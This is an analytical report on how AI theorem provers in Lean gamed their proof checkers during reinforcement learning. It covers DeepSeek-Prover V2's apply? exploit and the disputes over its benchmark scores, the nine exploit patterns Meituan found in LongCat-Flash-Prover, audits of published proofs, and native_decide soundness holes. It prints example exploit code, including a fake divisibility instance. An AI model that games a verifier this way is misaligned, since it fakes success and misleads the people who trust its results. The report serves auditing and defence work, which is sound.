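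The cardinal version of the exploit also works only when the goal compares natural numbers, as in both Appendix B proofs, but many competition problems are about real numbers or integers. Vamshi and Yang found that the model sometimes wrote the pattern on the miniF2F test set and two physics benchmarks, but none of those attempts produced an accepted false proof. On one physics benchmark, the pattern appeared for 1 of 200 problems. Vamshi and Yang suspect the model doesn't know the material well enough to write the surrounding code.

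A trick that works only on certain goals would appear only occasionally even if training had strongly reinforced it, so its rarity is weak evidence that the model didn't learn it. The evidence as a whole suggests that the model did learn the trick, but it is much less clear when.

### DeepSeek's reply

Xin, the only co-author who posted in the discussion, had left the project before its final stage. On 2 May Xin said that the team was on holiday and unlikely to respond before 6 May. Meanwhile, Rute asked the team to re-check every proof behind a claimed score, report any changes, have Tsoukalas verify the PutnamBench results and use a newer version of Lean next time. On 14 May he noted that the team had not responded to anything. Xin replied that DeepSeek rarely discusses its work directly with the public, but that the team was checking its results with the benchmark maintainers.

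DeepSeek answered publicly in a revised version of the paper. Rute noticed the revision on 4 August, a few weeks after DeepSeek had posted it, and wrote in the forum thread that it now covered the "reward hacking bug". According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. Vamshi and Yang add that the revision connects the bug with `apply?` and names the two cardinal lemmas.

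In April, Ren and colleagues had praised the same behaviour as a newly discovered skill, useful for problems that needed "nuanced manipulation of cardinal values". On 2 May, Zhu said that the whole paragraph probably needed a rewrite, though he allowed that learning to exploit a bug in the proving environment was still skill discovery in a sense. Ren and colleagues accept his main point in the revision.

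The April version of the paper described the cardinal lemmas as "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's output. The revised version, as quoted by GasStationManager, uses the same two words to describe the exploit. If this only repeats the earlier observation, it does not support the new claim that the exploit was absent, because a search for cardinals would miss a false proof that got its stray universe level in some other way. The false proof in the miniF2F file got it from `Type*`.

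### Which model wrote the miniF2F proof

DeepSeek also replaced its archive of miniF2F solutions, and the new one lacks the false proof. In the paper's table of problems solved by the 671B model, the score for one group of algebra problems in the validation half fell from 18 to 17 out of 18. GasStationManager took this as evidence that the 671B model had written the false proof. If so, DeepSeek's statement that the larger model did not use the exploit would be wrong.

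The April paper suggests another possibility. Despite the table's title, DeepSeek collected the validation results during training, according to the caption, and used the finished 671B model only on the problems still unsolved. That last step added two solutions, marked separately in the table, both to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The other 220, including all 18 in the affected group, came from the earlier stage.

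Ren and colleagues attribute a 90.2% success rate on the validation half (220 of 244 problems) to a combination of two other models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, split each problem into smaller steps, and a 7B prover, earlier than the one DeepSeek later released, proved the steps. That earlier prover may well have written the false proof, in which case the change in the table is not evidence against the 671B model.

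If this reading is right, the released 7B model could have learned the trick by imitation before reinforcement learning strengthened it, because DeepSeek later trained the model's direct mode on accepted proofs of this kind. The cardinal version might still have developed separately, since the miniF2F proof does not use it. This argument relies on a caption and a percentage, and DeepSeek could settle the question by saying which model produced the file.

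Other researchers have since relied on the revision. *Prover Agent* (2025), a paper on a system that searches for proofs in Lean, takes its DeepSeek figures from the second version because the bug "has been fixed" there. For a reliable baseline, it uses its own rerun of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B.

### From 49 to 47 on PutnamBench

Doubts about two proofs quickly spread to the whole PutnamBench score. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, as writing that the forum discussion suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense". Forum members had seen only two PutnamBench proofs, both from the 7B model. The headline score of 49 came from the 671B model, and those 49 proofs were still unpublished.

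On 6 May the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked in the thread for the true number, because he was giving a talk in Oxford three hours later with "about 40" on his slide. Rute answered that nobody knew, but he expected it to be very close to 49. Only one miniF2F proof had turned out to be false, and the paper described the cardinal trick as peculiar to the 7B model. Buzzard told his audience that DeepSeek might well have beaten the previous record and that official confirmation was still to come.

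By then Tsoukalas had the proofs, and on 3 June he reported that all 49 had passed SafeVerify, which compares each theorem with a trusted copy and re-checks its proof. He had also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found two with small mistakes that made them much easier than intended. He sent DeepSeek corrected versions, and the count was then 47 of 657 problems solved, with 1,024 attempts at each. This was still a record by a wide margin, and he called the model a "step change improvement".

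Both deductions from the 671B model's PutnamBench score were for errors in the benchmark, so the `apply?` fault did not lower the score. Another forum user, Joseph Myers, had been asking about such errors since the day of the release. He also pointed out that they can lower a score, since some of the unsolved problems may be impossible to prove as stated.

Tsoukalas's check did not cover the 13 further problems that Ren and colleagues had credited to the 7B model alone. The April paper's combined total of 62 was therefore never confirmed in the same way, and according to DeepSeek's later account, at least some of it was false. Lin and colleagues soon broke the record, reporting 86 problems solved by the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 model with 184 attempts at each.

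### How far outsiders could get

The forum users showed beyond reasonable doubt that the fault exists, because anyone can install Lean 4.9.0 and watch it accept a false theorem. They didn't need DeepSeek's help, but they did need some luck, because DeepSeek had chosen two false proofs to showcase in the appendix and a third had ended up in the public archive. If the appendix had contained two ordinary proofs instead, the 7B model's strange results might have stood for much longer.

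DeepSeek picked the two printed proofs to illustrate the use of cardinals, so the fact that both are false is only weak evidence of how common the exploit was in the model's other PutnamBench solutions. Because DeepSeek had released the weights, Vamshi and Yang could sample the model more than a year later and estimate how often it relies on `apply?`. Sampling cannot recover the reward history, because the weights do not record which outputs the checker accepted during training.

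The case shows that a model can find a fault that Lean's own developers seem not to have known about, and that the model's developers can mistake the result for mathematical skill. It is not enough to support the broader claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Only one model is known to have used this loophole, and Xin saw no sign that V1.5, which had the same loophole, exploited it. Testing the broader claim would take someone who can watch the reward during training, close the loophole and train again.

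## LongCat-Flash-Prover: a developer compares an exploiting run with a repaired one

In March 2026, Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, reported that the share of accepted proofs had jumped while it was training LongCat-Flash-Prover. Its engineers traced the jump to gaps in their checker, closed them, and trained again from the point where the problem had started. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives figures for both versions of the run, whereas DeepSeek never published comparable evidence.

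### The surge near step 80

Meituan tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that the checker accepted at each training step. Around the 80th step, the rate rose sharply. Meituan had chosen training problems that the model could solve only sometimes, so it expected some improvement, but a sudden jump across the training set was suspicious.

The checker required only that Lean compile the file and that the text of the target theorem match the original, so the model could edit everything else in the file.

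The checker needed to allow code above the theorem because Meituan trains the model to break a hard theorem into helper lemmas, which go there in the file. One sketch in the paper is for a 1969 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 also divides the sum of the divisors of n. The model first states four lemmas about remainders and divisibility by 3 and 8, and then derives the theorem from them. But Lean accepts many other commands in the same place, and some of them change what the theorem below means.

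The resulting exploits were much more general than DeepSeek's `apply?` exploit, which needed two mistakes in the same proof and worked only on certain goals. A model that can add its own axiom can "prove" any theorem in one line. This may be why the pass rate rose suddenly rather than gradually.

Meituan's training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, probably also helped the exploit spread. Suppose that 31 of 32 attempts pass by an exploit and the last is an honest attempt that fails. In standard GRPO, each accepted attempt has an advantage of about 0.18 and the failed one has an advantage of about −5.6, so the update pushes the model strongly away from the honest attempt. Honest proofs of difficult theorems often fail, while a general exploit almost never does, so once the exploit is common, training discourages the model from trying anything else.

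### Nine patterns

Meituan sorted the tricks in the exploiting model's proofs into nine patterns. It illustrated them with `putnam_2025_b3`, a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition.

In two of the patterns, Lean never checks the original theorem. The model can keep the theorem's name but replace its statement with something trivial, such as `True ↔ True`. Or it can leave the theorem intact and write `#exit` above it, which makes Lean stop processing the file there. Both checks then pass, because Lean compiles only the text above `#exit` and the text comparison finds the theorem below it.

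The model can also add assumptions. In Meituan's example, it declares an axiom that `False` holds and derives the theorem from that. The same pattern includes the keyword `opaque`, which introduces a constant and hides its definition from later proofs. Mathematicians use the `variable` command to avoid repeating assumptions. In a separate pattern, the model can use it to attach a contradictory premise to the theorem without changing the theorem's text.

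Three patterns alter the meaning of the statement:

- The model redefines a concept that the statement uses. Meituan's example is a power function that always returns 0, so that the difference between two powers is also 0. Every number divides 0, which makes a condition about divisors trivial.
- It declares a local instance, which changes what a symbol such as the divisibility sign stands for.
- It tampers with a definition that came with the problem. If the problem had defined `year` as 2025, the model could change it to 15. The difference 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ would then become 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ, which is again 0.

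Tampering of this last kind could realistically happen on PutnamBench, because some of its problems store the answer in a separate definition above the theorem. In a 1990 problem printed in the paper, the task is to find the formula for a sequence, and the answer, n! + 2ⁿ, has its own definition. If the answer were a set of numbers instead, a model could define it as "the set of numbers that satisfy the condition in the question", which would make the theorem true by definition.

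The last two patterns bypass Lean's safety checks or its syntax. The keywords `unsafe` and `partial` relax the requirement that a recursive definition must terminate. In Meituan's example, the main result and a helper rely on each other, so the argument is circular. The model can also write macros, notation or other front-end extensions, which can replace Lean's normal translation of the source text or suppress errors.

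Meituan wrote up the examples as demonstrations for the appendix, not as a record of what the model produced. Four of them change the text of the target theorem, which the old checker was supposed to catch. One makes the statement trivial, and another turns the `theorem` into an `unsafe def`. The examples for the power function and `year` rewrite the formula in the statement, on the stated assumption that the problem had used those definitions.

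Meituan does not say how often each pattern occurred, so the model may have used all nine regularly, or relied on one or two and produced the others only a few times.

### How redefining divisibility trivialises a Putnam problem

The local instance is the subtlest of the nine because the theorem's text stays exactly the same. The problem concerns a non-empty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is in S too. Must S contain all the positive integers? The answer is yes, and the formal statement includes it:

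```lean
theorem putnam_2025_b3 :
    ((True) : Prop) ↔
    ∀ S : Set ℕ,
    S.Nonempty →
    (∀ n ∈ S, 0 < n) →
    (∀ n ∈ S, ∀ d : ℕ, 0 < d → d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n) → d ∈ S) →
    S = {n : ℕ | 0 < n} := by
  sorry
```

`True ↔` encodes the answer "yes", since a statement equivalent to `True` is true. The next lines introduce S and require it to be non-empty and contain only positive numbers. The long line is the condition about divisors, where `d ∣ m` means that d divides m. The last line of the statement is the conclusion.

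A genuine proof needs some number theory. *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026), from the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the competition, gives a proof by induction. If S contains every positive integer below n, it is enough to find a smaller positive integer m for which n divides 2025ᵐ − 15ᵐ. Since m is in S, the condition then puts n in S too.

The difference factors as 15ᵐ(135ᵐ − 1). The first factor supplies any factors of 3 and 5 in n. Euler's theorem gives an exponent m for which the rest of n divides the second factor. The proof also needs a short estimate to show that this m is smaller than n. For example, 7 divides 135³ − 1, so m = 3 works for n = 7, and 7 is in S because 3 is.

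The exploit puts one line above the theorem:

```lean
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

This line defines divisibility on the natural numbers as a relation that holds between any two numbers.

Lean allows this because the divisibility sign has no fixed meaning. Mathematicians use it for natural numbers, integers, polynomials and many other objects, so Lean treats it as shorthand for an operation called `Dvd.dvd`. That operation takes a hidden argument, called an instance, which contains the definition for the type in question. When the elaborator processes `d ∣ m`, it searches for a suitable instance and fills it in. If several have the same priority, the most recently defined one takes precedence, according to the Lean Language Reference. The new line comes after the library's definition, so the elaborator uses the fake instance.

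The fake definition makes the condition on S much stronger. Suppose S contains 1. Under the real definition, S must also contain the divisors of 2025 − 15 = 2010, such as 2, 3, 5 and 67, but 7 does not divide 2010, so proving that S contains 7 takes the longer route. Under the fake definition, every number "divides" 2010, including 7, so a single element of S is enough to prove in one step that S contains all the positive integers.

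Meituan's demonstration proof therefore needs no number theory. It takes an arbitrary positive number d and an element n of S, which exists because S is non-empty. `trivial` then proves that d divides 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, because that claim now means `True`. The condition on S then puts d in S. The rest of the proof only converts this result into the set equality in the theorem.

Lean's kernel correctly accepts this, because it receives the statement with the fake instance already filled in. The proof contains no `sorry` and uses no extra axioms, and the old checker finds the theorem's source text unchanged.

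The paper's caption describes this pattern as a fake instance for a type with no members, such as `False`, but the code redefines divisibility, so the pattern probably covers both.

### The repair

Meituan wrote a small parser that turns Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the commands and expressions in a file. The new checker parses both the original problem and the model's output, compares the trees, and looks for the forbidden components. Because this parser is separate from Lean, a macro in the submitted file cannot change how the rest of the file is parsed, as it can with Lean's own parser.

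However, the parser works on source code and does not determine which instance Lean will use. In the divisibility example, the theorem has the same syntax tree before and after the exploit. The check can catch the exploit only by detecting the extra `local instance` command, and it cannot determine whether that command is harmful. A rule against new instances would also reject some legitimate proofs, such as one that registers the fact that 7 is prime as an instance in order to use certain library results about 7. A comparison in the core language would detect the changed definition directly.

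Meituan also could not rely on banning a list of words. Its search procedure for hard theorems gives the model lemmas the system has already proved, written as axioms to save space. The model may use these axioms but may not add its own, so a check must compare its output with the original problem to identify which axioms were added.

The nine patterns also leave out `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on compiled code. The sketch for the 1969 problem uses it to confirm that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. This is obviously true, but the use of `native_decide` suggests that Meituan permits a tactic that other evaluators ban or restrict.

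Meituan resumed training from the step 80 checkpoint with the new checker, and the surge did not return.

### The comparison on 1,024 training problems

Meituan then compared the exploiting model at step 100 with the repaired model, the one trained under the new reward, at step 96. Both wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems, and Meituan applied the checks one after another:

| Proofs that pass | Exploiting model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
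|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| and the target theorem is unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| and the syntax tree is acceptable | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The second row shows the proofs the old checker would have accepted. The tree check rejected 713 of the exploiting model's 999 proofs (71%) and 203 of the repaired model's 702 (29%). The old checker would have put the exploiting model far ahead, but the repaired model had 74% more proofs that passed every check.

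In the table, only four of the exploiting model's compiled proofs failed the comparison of the target theorem, so the model rarely replaced the statement openly in this sample. This is expected, because the old reward already penalised such replacements and training had favoured tricks that the old checker could not detect.

This comparison is better evidence about cause than anything in the DeepSeek case. Both models started from the same weights at step 80, and the main difference between them was the reward. The gap of about 21 percentage points in the last row is roughly ten times what chance variation would normally produce in a sample of this size. But Meituan reports only one run of each kind, and reinforcement learning runs can diverge for many reasons, so a second pair might show a larger or smaller gap. The exploiting model trained for four more steps, which probably matters little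 and would have favoured that model if more training helps.

Why the repaired model did better is less clear. Meituan gives no figures for step 80, so the repaired model may have become better at proving theorems, or the exploiting model may have stopped writing proofs it could still have found. The second explanation is at least as plausible because the two runs had trained separately for at most 20 steps. Fake proofs also earned the same reward as real ones, which gave the exploiting model little incentive to attempt real ones.

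The tree check might also have rejected honest proofs, in which case both figures in the last row are too low. This could explain the whole difference only if at least 213 of the exploiting model's 713 rejected proofs (30%) were honest, or more if the check also rejected honest proofs by the repaired model. That seems unlikely for a model that suddenly "solved" nearly every problem. A smaller effect is quite possible. The new reward also taught the repaired model to avoid whatever the check forbids, so some of its gain may come from writing the same mathematics in a permitted form.

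The new checker rejected 203 of the repaired model's proofs, more than a quarter of those that would have satisfied the old checker. That is awkward for Meituan's claim that the repair effectively suppressed the cheating, and more so for the abstract's mention of eliminating it. The repaired model may have kept some of the cheating it learned before step 80, when the surge was already under way, and 16 steps may not have been enough to remove it. Or many of the 203 may be honest proofs that broke a strict rule. A reader could tell by looking at a few dozen of them, but Meituan has published no breakdown.

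The table also doesn't describe the model that people can download. Meituan trained LongCat-Flash-Prover in several rounds, and in its account it doesn't say which round this run belonged to or how long training continued afterwards. The model card for the released weights mentions the legality check, Meituan's name for the tree comparison, but not the run that made it necessary.

### Scores from looser checkers

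Meituan blames the gaps on "the existing open-source evaluation pipeline", which it doesn't name. Its own Lean server follows the Kimina Lean Server, but the weakness it describes is in the separate software that checks whether the model changed the problem. Any pipeline that accepted a file because it compiled and contained the right theorem could have had the same weakness.

Some evaluators were already stricter. *FATE* (2025), a series of formal algebra benchmarks, came out four months before Meituan's paper. Its checker rejects any proof that contains keywords such as `axiom`, `opaque` or `unsafe`. It also requires the problem's original definitions, instances and lemmas to appear unchanged and in the right order. These rules block several of the nine patterns. They still allow the model to add its own definitions, and the published description includes no rule against a new instance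 like the one for divisibility.

A loose checker inflates a model's score only if the model exploits it. This risk is greatest when the developer also used the checker as the training reward, as Meituan did. The company's exploiting model would have scored 97.6% on the training problems under the old rules and 27.9% under the new ones. The gap shows how large the error can get, but it would be wrong to assume the same gap for other provers, because a model that never learned these tricks could get an accurate score from the same checker.

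Vamshi and Yang reported clean results for the Goedel and Kimina models, but their audit looked for hidden `sorry`s. A proof that relies on a redefined symbol doesn't contain one, so these results don't rule out the patterns that Meituan found.

Meituan's comparison tables mix scores from different checkers. It tested its model with the stricter rules but took many of its rivals' scores from their developers' reports, and marked them as such. In the table for larger numbers of attempts, all the rivals' scores come from outside sources. If exploits inflated any of these scores, Meituan's lead is larger than it looks. Meituan also replaced benchmark statements it judged faulty with versions written by its own model, so its scores and the imported ones do not always refer to the same theorems, which could skew the comparison in either direction.

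Two of the imported figures differ in reliability. The table gives DeepSeek's 671B model 7.1% on PutnamBench, which matches the corrected count of 47 problems that George Tsoukalas confirmed rather than the original 49. It gives the 7B model 1.4%, or about nine problems, which matches the April 2025 count for that model's reasoning mode. Nobody has published a check of those nine proofs.

Meituan has released the source code of its tree check, so other developers can run it on proofs they kept, and outsiders can run it on published proofs.

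## What re-checking the published proofs found

Two developers, DeepSeek and the Numina-Kimi collaboration that built Kimina-Prover, published all the proofs behind their miniF2F test scores. Anyone with the right version of Lean can compile these files to check the proofs, without running the model or trusting the developer's checker. Lean users did so in May 2025, and a larger audit followed in 2026. These checks found one false proof, the one already discussed on the Lean forum, and eleven proofs that count as valid only if one trusts Lean's compiler.

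### DeepSeek's 439 proofs

The archive that Ren and colleagues released held 217 proofs for the test half of miniF2F, which matches the published 88.9%, and 222 for the validation half. Deming Xu searched the files for `apply?` and found it in only one, the false proof about arithmetic and geometric means. A text search only finds exploits that somebody has already thought of, so Xu and others also ran the whole archive through Lean, using version 4.9.0 or a release candidate of it:

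| Re-check | What it relied on | Proofs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Auguste Poiroux, with LeanInteract | Lean's messages | none |
| Xu, full build | Lean's messages | one, through a timeout |
| Xu, axiom check | the axioms behind each theorem | the false proof and `mathd_numbertheory_221` |
| RexWang, axiom check | the axioms behind each theorem | the false proof |
| GasStationManager, with SafeVerify | kernel re-check, comparison of statements, axioms | the false proof and, at first, `mathd_numbertheory_221` |

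Both re-checks that relied on messages missed the false proof for the same reason DeepSeek's own checker had. The timeout in Xu's build was an accident. It happened because Xu, while browsing the files, had disabled a line that lifts Lean's time limit.

The model's proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221` is sound but needs a lot of memory. The problem is to show that exactly 11 positive integers below 1,000 have three divisors. The proof uses `rfl`, which makes Lean work out both sides of an equation and compare the results, and this filled the 16 GB of memory on Xu's laptop. RexWang measured memory use of about 17.8 GB. GasStationManager reran SafeVerify on a larger machine, and the proof passed.

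That leaves one false proof in 439. Removing it lowers the validation result from 222 to 221 of 244 problems, or from 91.0% to 90.6%, and leaves the test score unchanged.

The SafeVerify check could have missed a line that the model added above a theorem. The tool compares each theorem with a reference copy. Because several versions of miniF2F were in circulation, Thomas Zhu suggested making the reference copies from DeepSeek's own files by replacing each proof with `sorry`. GasStationManager thought this was acceptable here, provided the model had added nothing above the theorems. An added line, such as the fake definition of divisibility in Meituan's example, would have been in both copies, and the comparison would have succeeded. Nobody in the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread reported finding such a line.

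GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, also re-checked two of the proofs without Lean by asking OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to judge them. Both models noticed the `apply?` in the false proof, but they also rejected the sound proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221` because they could not follow its chained tactics.

GasStationManager then had them assess only the intermediate claims, and reported that they had correctly confirmed every one, including the inequality that `apply?` was supposed to prove. That inequality is false as the prover wrote it. Zhu had pointed out two days earlier that its exponent, 1/m, is a division of natural numbers, which Lean rounds down to 0 whenever m is greater than 1. For two numbers that are both 0, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1.

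### Proofs that fail in a newer Lean

RexWang also tried the archive in Lean 4.19.0, the stable release at the time, and 73 proofs failed, about one in six. RexWang's breakdown suggests that the failures came from changes between Lean versions rather than from cheating. Most involved library theorems whose names had changed since 4.9.0. In others, Lean grouped the parts of an expression differently, ran out of stack space, or could not complete a step with `norm_cast`, a tactic that handles conversions between number types. Seven of the 73 passed once RexWang raised a limit on recursion depth.

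None of this counts against the model, which wrote its proofs for the library it had trained on. If the kernel accepted a proof in 4.9.0, the theorem is still proved even if a name was changed later.

It does make error messages harder to interpret. In these re-checks, "unknown constant" could mean three things:

- In Lean 4.9.0, `#print axioms` printed it for the false theorem, because Lean had silently dropped that theorem.
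- It also appeared for `mathd_numbertheory_221`, because Lean had run out of memory before storing the theorem.
- In 4.19.0, it usually meant that a proof cited a library lemma by its old name.

An auditor who expects errors from differences between Lean versions can also miss a real fault. On 1 May, Poiroux opened the false proof in Lean's online editor, which ran a newer version, and saw the universe error that Lean 4.9.0 had hidden. Poiroux called it "a weird message" and thought the file looked fine, until Simon Sorg pointed out that the output also contained a `sorry` warning.

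A fair re-check has to use the developer's original versions of Lean and Mathlib, which may contain the fault the model exploited. The auditor can avoid this problem by checking which axioms each proof depends on instead of relying on Lean's messages.

*SafeVerify* has separate branches for re-checking the published proofs, one with Lean 4.9.0 for DeepSeek's and one with Lean 4.15.0 for Kimina's. Auditors will need these branches for some time. In *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread*, Bailey (2025) said in December that the team had no plans to support Lean versions after 4.15 for the models it had already released.

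### Kimina-Prover's 197 proofs

The Numina and Kimi teams released their test proofs on 16 April 2025, two days after Eric Wieser asked which problems the model had solved. The archive contains 197 proofs for the 244 test problems, which matches the 80.7% reported in *Kimina-Prover Preview*. One proof is 23,636 characters long and seems to be mostly repetition.

In the *Kimina Prover Preview* discussion thread, team members said they used Lean 4.15.0 for both training and their copy of miniF2F. The paper refers to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which ran on Lean 4.9, but most likely only as the source of the formal statements. If so, Kimina-Prover could not have learned DeepSeek's `apply?` exploit, which stopped working after Lean 4.12.0.

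GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on the archive in late May. Every proof passed except eleven that use `native_decide`.

Without those eleven, the score would be 186 of 244, or 76.2%. That is a lower bound on what the model could have scored with the tactic banned, since some of its other attempts at the same problems may have avoided it. It is still higher than the 72.95% that BFS-Prover, a 7B model, reached in February 2025, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The eleven proofs matter more for deciding what a proof may rely on than for Kimina-Prover's standing at the time.

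### How native_decide works

Some claims can be settled by calculation. The count behind `mathd_numbertheory_221` is one of them, and `native_decide` can handle it in one line:

```lean
example : ((Finset.range 1000).filter
    (fun n => n.divisors.card = 3)).card = 11 := by
  native_decide
```

The statement is that 11 of the numbers from 0 to 999 have three divisors. The ordinary tactic `decide` would have the kernel do the calculation in Lean's core language, which is reliable but slow. `native_decide` compiles the calculation into machine code and runs it. If the answer is "true", it adds an axiom stating that the calculation gives that result, according to Lean's documentation of the underlying function. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean, put the speedup at several orders of magnitude.

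Auditors recognise such proofs by the axiom they use. Up to Lean 4.28, all of them shared one general axiom that the compiler can be trusted. Since 4.29.0, each calculation gets its own axiom with `_native` in its name, so a reader can see how many of a proof's results depend on trusting the compiler. The Lean Language Reference says that external checkers cannot verify these proofs because the checkers have no access to the compiler.

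For that reason, a proof can fail SafeVerify even when the theorem is true. Oleg Murk discovered this when the tool rejected a `native_decide` proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Proving False with compiled code

The `native_decide` tactic can prove false results when a function's compiled code disagrees with its logical definition. A programmer can cause this with the `implemented_by` attribute, which gives a function a faster compiled substitute. Lean doesn't check that the substitute computes the same thing as the original. If the two differ, `native_decide` can establish a result that the kernel can refute, and any statement follows from the contradiction.

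*Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, a forum thread opened by Rute (2025), contains a less obvious method. Lean measures its own work in units called heartbeats, and Robin Arnez wrote a function that reads the counter. In Lean's logic, a function must return the same output for the same input, but the compiled version of this function returns a different number as the counter advances. `native_decide` runs it on two equal inputs and confirms that the outputs differ. An ordinary tactic then proves that the outputs are equal, and the contradiction proves `False`.

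Rute found this example especially interesting because it fits inside a single proof and uses only common tactics. Even a prover allowed to write only the proof of a fixed theorem could produce it. It looked fixed in July 2025, but Rute and Arnez showed that small variations still worked. Cameron Zwarich, who was preparing a repair, wanted to start with the faults people were most likely to hit when running reinforcement learning against Mathlib.

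Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent checker for Lean, thinks the problem goes beyond individual bugs. In *Trusting native_decide*, a thread started by Voss (2025), he called the compiler "unsound by design" because users can extend it with unverified code. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) argued that anyone who accepts the tactic trusts both the compiler and "an unbounded set of extensions" to it. He considered the axiom useful only for confirming that a proof does not use the tactic. He made this argument a year before Lean began to list each calculation separately.

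### Whether Kimina's use was an exploit

Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, and SafeVerify rejects it by default. The eleven proofs therefore fail both standards, even if every theorem is true. Banning the tactic during training also has a practical purpose, because a reward that accepts it also accepts any false proof it makes possible, and a model that uses it often has more chances to find one by accident.

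Kimina-Prover can be defended on the grounds that it followed its rules. The reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, and Lean accepts `native_decide`. The teams counted the eleven proofs that use it as solutions and published them with the tactic visible. Nothing suggests that they had told the model not to use it.

The calculations also seem harmless. GasStationManager asked o3 about one and learned that the calculation counted the elements of a small set. Mert Ünsal, one of the developers, had similarly noticed during training that the model sometimes learned to solve a problem by enumeration, for example by showing that a property fails for every integer up to 68 and holds for 69, which a person would also use a computer to check.

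In December, GasStationManager (2025) provided better evidence in *Automated verification of native_decide*, using an AI agent to replace the tactic with reasoning that the kernel can check. The agent succeeded on every Kimina proof it tried, but it tried only "a few." The theorems in those proofs are therefore true, and the compiler had not caused Lean to accept a false one. Because another AI wrote the replacements, they do not show that Kimina-Prover could have proved the theorems without the tactic.

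GasStationManager was "somewhat conflicted" about the tactic, but thought a developer could reasonably permit it after considering the risks and deciding before training. Kim Morrison wanted developers to turn it off by default and hoped that new automation would soon do small calculations efficiently inside the kernel.

On this evidence, the eleven proofs are not exploits. The model used a tactic that its developers' checker permitted, apparently for its intended purpose. DeepSeek's false proof, by contrast, omits the main step and would be invalid under any rules. However, Kimina-Prover's 80.7% rests on a weaker standard of proof than a score obtained with only the three standard axioms, so a table that lists the two side by side should mention the difference.

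### ProofGate and the missing proof

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, audited both archives again with the Mathlib version that each developer had used. They applied two standards, one that allows only the three standard axioms and one that also trusts the compiler:

| Archive | Proofs | Pass with the three axioms only | Pass if the compiler is trusted |
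|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both halves | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover, test half | 197 | 186 | 197 |

The eleven exceptions are again the `native_decide` proofs, so two separate audits agree on Kimina-Prover. Yang and colleagues had also planned to cover Goedel-Prover-V2, but its "released proofs" for miniF2F were just the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

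Judging by the totals, Yang and colleagues almost certainly audited DeepSeek's replacement archive rather than the original, which would explain why the perfect result for DeepSeek differs from the May 2025 finding. The original archive had 439 proofs, and the replacement, which omits the false one, has 438 if nothing else changed.

A careless count of the original archive would also show 438 passes and no failures, because Lean 4.9.0 drops the false theorem and a program that lists the axioms of every stored theorem would skip it. The abstract of *ProofGate* does not identify which version of the archive the audit used. In either case, the audit confirms the other 438 proofs but is not evidence that DeepSeek's model never used the exploit.

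Yang and colleagues call the system Kimina-Prover-72B, the name of a model released in July 2025, but the 197 proofs in the audit match the April preview, which also had 72 billion parameters. The audit therefore did not check the July model's higher score, which *From Solvers to Research* reports as 92.2% with the help of a search procedure. That score would be 225 proofs.

### The attempts nobody published

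These audits are close to the best possible evidence about a prover's score on a fixed benchmark, because they cover every proof in the archives and anyone can repeat them.

The published proofs show much less about how the models behave, because each archive contains only one successful proof per problem. DeepSeek allowed up to 8,192 attempts at each of the 244 test problems, or about two million in all, and published 217 proofs. The Kimina teams allowed the same number of attempts and published 197. If a model found both a valid proof and a false one for the same problem, the archive may contain only the valid one. The archives also omit rejected attempts, which could show whether a model kept trying a trick that the checker caught.

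Few or no public proofs may support scores on other benchmarks, as with the PutnamBench problems that DeepSeek credited to its 7B model alone.

Vamshi and Yang give an example of what the archive leaves out. They had the released 7B model attempt `putnam_1997_b5`, a problem about towers of powers of 2. One of its proofs looks like a normal induction, with a base case, an inductive step and a few closing lines. The inductive step tries several tactics in turn and falls back on `apply?` if they all fail. The file compiled on the Kimina Lean Server and contained no visible `sorry`, but an axiom check listed `sorryAx`. Vamshi and Yang confirmed that the proof depended on the `apply?` branch by removing it, after which the proof no longer compiled.

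New samples like this one cannot substitute for the proofs that the model wrote during training. Each round of reinforcement learning produced 8,192 attempted proofs, 32 for each of 256 problems, and only DeepSeek could say how many of the accepted ones were false.

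## Valid proofs of wrongly formalised problems

One of DeepSeek's 217 proofs for the test half of miniF2F is valid and passed every re-check of the archive, but the model did not solve the problem, because the formal statement doesn't match it. Thomas Zhu reported the case, `mathd_algebra_275`, on 1 May 2025 in *ProverBench*, a forum thread opened by Rute (2025).

### A fourth root that equals 1

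The problem is to find the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 6x + 2, given that the same root raised to the power 3x − 3 is 1/5. A student can solve it without finding x. Squaring the given value shows that the root to the power 6x − 6 is 1/25, and multiplying by the eighth power of the root, which is 11² = 121, gives 121/25.

DeepSeek took its copy of miniF2F from the Numina and Kimi teams, who state the problem like this:

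```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  sorry
```

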